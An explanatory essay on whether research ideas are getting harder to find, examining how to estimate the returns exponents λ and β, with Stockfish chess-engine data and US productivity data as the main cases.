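If researchers need more and more effort for each further 10% gain, either ideas are getting harder to find or economists are counting them in the wrong unit. To choose between these explanations, we need at least the difficulty exponent β, which we can't work out from a record of steady growth.

In the earlier example, productivity grows by 2% a year and research effort by 4%, so r is 0.5. Any pair of exponents with a ratio of 0.5 fits these data equally well.

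| λ | β | Percentage gains from a fixed team | Absolute gains from a fixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | shrink | shrink |
| 0.5 | 1 | shrink | stay the same |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | shrink | grow |

If β is 2, progress is getting harder in both units, but if β is 1, the apparent decline comes entirely from counting in percentages. More years of steady growth would not help determine which value is right.

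Real data are never perfectly steady, but they can come close. In the US data that Bloom and colleagues used, TFP and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that these 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three years in which the two series moved independently.

### Doubling research effort

Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation for what happens when growth isn't steady. In the notation used here, with g_A and g_I for the growth rates of efficiency and effort, it is

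proportional change in g_A per year = λ × g_I − β × g_A

In steady growth the left side is zero, which leaves one equation for two unknown exponents. A sudden change in effort provides another.

Suppose λ is 1 and a team of constant size is raising efficiency by 10% a year. The team then doubles in size and stays there.

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate if β = 0 | Growth rate if β = 1 | Growth rate if β = 1 and the team had not doubled |
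|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 20% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 3.3% |

Growth doubles at once whether β is 0 or 1. It stays doubled if β is 0, but decays if β is 1, and after 20 years the larger team improves efficiency only 1.2 times as fast as the original team would have.

This comparison is easy because the two cases would have looked different even without the doubling. A harder test starts from identical histories. Suppose effort and efficiency have both tripled every year, so r is 1. Effort then doubles overnight and goes back to tripling every year.

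| Value of both λ and β | Growth rate just after the doubling, relative to before | Efficiency one year later, relative to its old trend | Efficiency in the long run, relative to its old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.67 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.38 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 1.08 times | 2 times |

The size of the jump in growth gives λ, and the speed at which the jump fades gives β. The long-run effect depends only on r, so it can't be used to estimate λ and β separately.

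In practice, nobody doubles research effort at random. Companies hire when a field looks promising, so faster progress may cause the extra effort rather than result from it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run experiments that give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Their aim is to learn how well one input replaces the other, but the experiments would also measure λ. They admit that this would be expensive, and mention using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Measuring β as well would require teams to keep their larger budgets until the gains began to fade, without sharing discoveries with each other.

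Even a perfect experiment would only measure β for a particular A. If it found that a fixed team adds constant amounts to efficiency, one person could say that percentage gains are getting harder, and another could count equal absolute gains as equal numbers of ideas. They would make the same forecasts, so only a separate count of discoveries could decide between them.

### Choosing between a score, its logarithm and its exponential

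Researchers can use the rule from Erdil and colleagues and let A be whichever of X, log X and exp X should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. Chess ratings, for example, tend to rise by a steady number of points rather than a steady percentage, so under this rule researchers would tend to use the exponential of the rating.

One objection to this rule is that it assumes the answer. We can test this with an invented case where we already know the answer. Suppose research effort grows exponentially and β is 0 for efficiency. The growth rate of efficiency then rises with effort, so efficiency grows faster than exponentially. Its logarithm grows exponentially, so under the rule we must replace efficiency with its logarithm, for which β is 1. Anyone who follows the rule strictly will therefore never report a β of 0.

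So the charge is correct, but the rule assumes that equal percentage gains take more and more effort, not equal effort as a critic might expect. Otherwise, exponentially growing effort would lead to faster than exponential growth. This assumption rules out Romer's model, where β is 0, before anyone looks at the data.

The rule also doesn't select a single unit. If X grows exponentially, so do its square and its square root, and each has a different r. The problem is worse with exponentials, because r then also depends on the value assigned to the starting year. Suppose US TFP rises in a straight line, as Philippon argues, while effort grows by 4.3% a year. The rule then selects the exponential of TFP. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, that exponential grows by about 2.45% a year and r is about 0.57. If TFP is set to 100 instead, r is about 57.

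The word "eventually" makes the rule compatible with most evidence, since a series that isn't growing exponentially may not have settled down yet. I would treat the rule as a reasonable way to find a scale on which the Jones equation might hold, but give it no weight as evidence about difficulty.

### The Stockfish study

The best data for estimating both exponents come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have been improving since before 2013. Erdil and colleagues had 255 usable measurements of its strength. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network where volunteers try out proposed changes to the program.

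Chess strength is measured as an Elo rating, so the researchers first had to convert it into efficiency. They assumed that a gain of 143 points is equivalent to multiplying computing time by e (about 2.72), which makes a doubling of efficiency worth 99 points. This matches *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's wiki, which gives 1.43 points for each 1% of extra speed in longer games. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 14 in 2021, the program had gained about 80 points a year over five years. Under the same assumption, that is 56% a year, close to the 55% in the study.

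The series has one large break, in August 2020, when the project added a small neural network as an alternative to its hand-written rules for judging a position. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports gains of 93 and 89 points in two sets of test games, so this one change nearly doubled efficiency, which normally took more than a year. Version 12, released a month later, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). The network design came from programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so the Fishtest count leaves out much of the work behind the biggest improvement in the data.

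Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the Jones equation that allows for occasional large jumps.

| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate is only 1.2 standard errors below an r of 1, the cut-off for acceleration, so the study can't rule out returns above that cut-off. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the result weak evidence against a runaway process, and gives it more weight than the estimates for other software because the data are better.

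The estimate of β is about seven standard errors above 0 and eight below 1, so neither equal percentage gains nor equal absolute gains in efficiency took constant effort. As efficiency rose, a fixed amount of testing produced smaller percentage gains but larger absolute gains. The estimate implies that at a constant rate of testing, a 10-point rating gain takes twice as long once the rating has risen by 208 points.

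Some evidence suggests that testing affects progress. A model in which the amount of testing has no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the model that included testing assigned the remaining 20% about 16 times as high a probability. But volunteers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Correcting for this would require a factor that changes the amount of testing but affects progress in no other way, and Erdil and colleagues found no suitable one.

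The conversion from ratings may be a bigger problem. *Useful data* warns that its figure applies to speedups of up to about 5%, but the study uses it for gains many times larger. The wiki also describes a direct test in which version 14 was given extra time against version 17. In the longer games, version 17 was 164 points ahead at equal time, which the study's formula would convert into a 3.1-fold gain in efficiency. But version 14 needed about 16 times as much time to match version 17 in those games, and about 6 times as much in short games.

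These versions came out 3.2 years apart. The later one is rated only 61 points higher in the longer games of the Computer Chess Index (2026), a gain of 19 points a year, so progress measured by ratings had slowed sharply. But efficiency, measured by computing time saved in long games, grew by 87% a year, faster than the study's average. If the formula also understates the later gains in the study's own data, its estimate of β is probably too high and its estimate of r too low.

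### Why dividing growth rates gave 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

On the fitted exponents, Stockfish was far from the steady growth that this division requires. With an r of 0.825 and effort growing by 23% a year, efficiency should settle at about 19% a year. The program was still young and its easy improvements had not run out, so it was growing much faster than that. Putting the average growth rates into the equation from Cunningham and colleagues gives

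0.392 × 23% − 0.476 × 55% ≈ −17%

so the growth rate itself should have been falling by about 17% a year. The simple division treats this temporary speed as permanent.

Close to steady growth, the error shrinks at a rate of λ × g_I, where g_I is the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish that is 9% a year, so half the error remains after nearly eight years. If effort triples every year, as it roughly has at AI companies, the error halves in about 19 months with the same λ. The division should therefore be less misleading for language models than for chess, provided that effort has been growing that fast for several years.

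### How assumptions about luck change the estimate

Research results vary for reasons unrelated to effort, and fitting a model requires an assumption about this variation. Erdil and colleagues compare several. In one, each unit of effort has its own luck, so good and bad luck partly cancel when effort is large. In another, all effort at a given moment shares the same luck.

A disappointing year lowers the estimate of λ much more if luck is separate for each unit of effort than if all units share it. Suppose one unit produces 10 points of progress on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the team quadruples and λ is 1, we expect 40 points, with a standard deviation of 6 if luck is separate and 12 if it is shared. If the larger team achieves only 25 points, that is 2.5 standard deviations below expectation with separate luck, which is strong evidence that λ is below 1. With shared luck,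 it is 1.25 standard deviations below, which could easily be chance.

Large jumps cause a similar problem. Under a model with bell-curve noise, an event like the arrival of the neural network is almost impossible, so fitting the model can distort the whole trend to make the jump more probable. Erdil and colleagues say that the choice of noise substantially affects λ, β and r, and that theory does little to narrow that choice. Their standard errors for Stockfish cover only the uncertainty within a single noise model, so the full uncertainty is larger.

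### What the US productivity data can't show

Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to Bloom and colleagues' US data for 1948 to 2014. They estimate β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. Neither exponent is estimated precisely, but if λ is positive, the ratio r is fairly well determined, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056.

They could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean research effort has no effect on productivity. They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research influences TFP, and that this strengthens Guzey and colleagues' objections to how the paper measures effort.

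The statistical point is right, but it is no reason to stop believing that research drives productivity. When two series rise together as closely as these, a test has little chance of detecting an effect even if research caused all of the growth. The data don't support the belief that research drives productivity either, and they are also compatible with a λ of 1. The claim that ideas are getting harder to find across the whole economy therefore depends on assuming a value for λ, as Bloom and colleagues did.

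### Estimates since 2024

Later work has mostly reused these results. *GATE* takes a single r of 1.25 from the software estimates, including chess, and combines it with a λ of 0.4 to get a β of 0.32. Its next calculation uses a λ of 0.14 for what appears to be the same exponent, which would make r only 0.44. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the work by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed study so far and its evidence inconclusive, but still recommends preparing for returns high enough to cause acceleration.

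Chan and colleagues cite a range of 1.2 to 1.9, which comes from new estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. Those subfields don't include chess, which has a lower value. The 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues divides two growth rates. None of this work tracks effort and efficiency closely enough over time to separate the exponents λ and β, so Stockfish is still the most informative case. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they split research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. That would improve the measure of effort, but separating the exponents would also require frequent measurements of efficiency over a period when the growth of effort changed.

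### What an estimate of returns should report

Readers could compare estimates of r much more easily if researchers reported four things with each one:

1. **The unit.** For Stockfish this is computing time saved, with 143 rating points counted as a factor of e.
2. **The value of r in at least two units.** The Stockfish estimate is 0.825 for efficiency and about 0.68 for the odds of winning, where 400 points mean ten to one. If the estimate is meant to predict acceleration, each value also needs its own cut-off.
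3. **The fit in each unit.** The odds of winning are a power of efficiency, so the equation fits both equally well. At least one alternative should be of a different kind, such as the rating itself. To make the comparison fair, researchers should convert every model's forecasts back to the same quantity before scoring them.
4. **The range of A.** At 55% a year, Stockfish's efficiency rose roughly 250-fold in a decade. The games with extra time suggest that the conversion from ratings had become unreliable by the top of that range.
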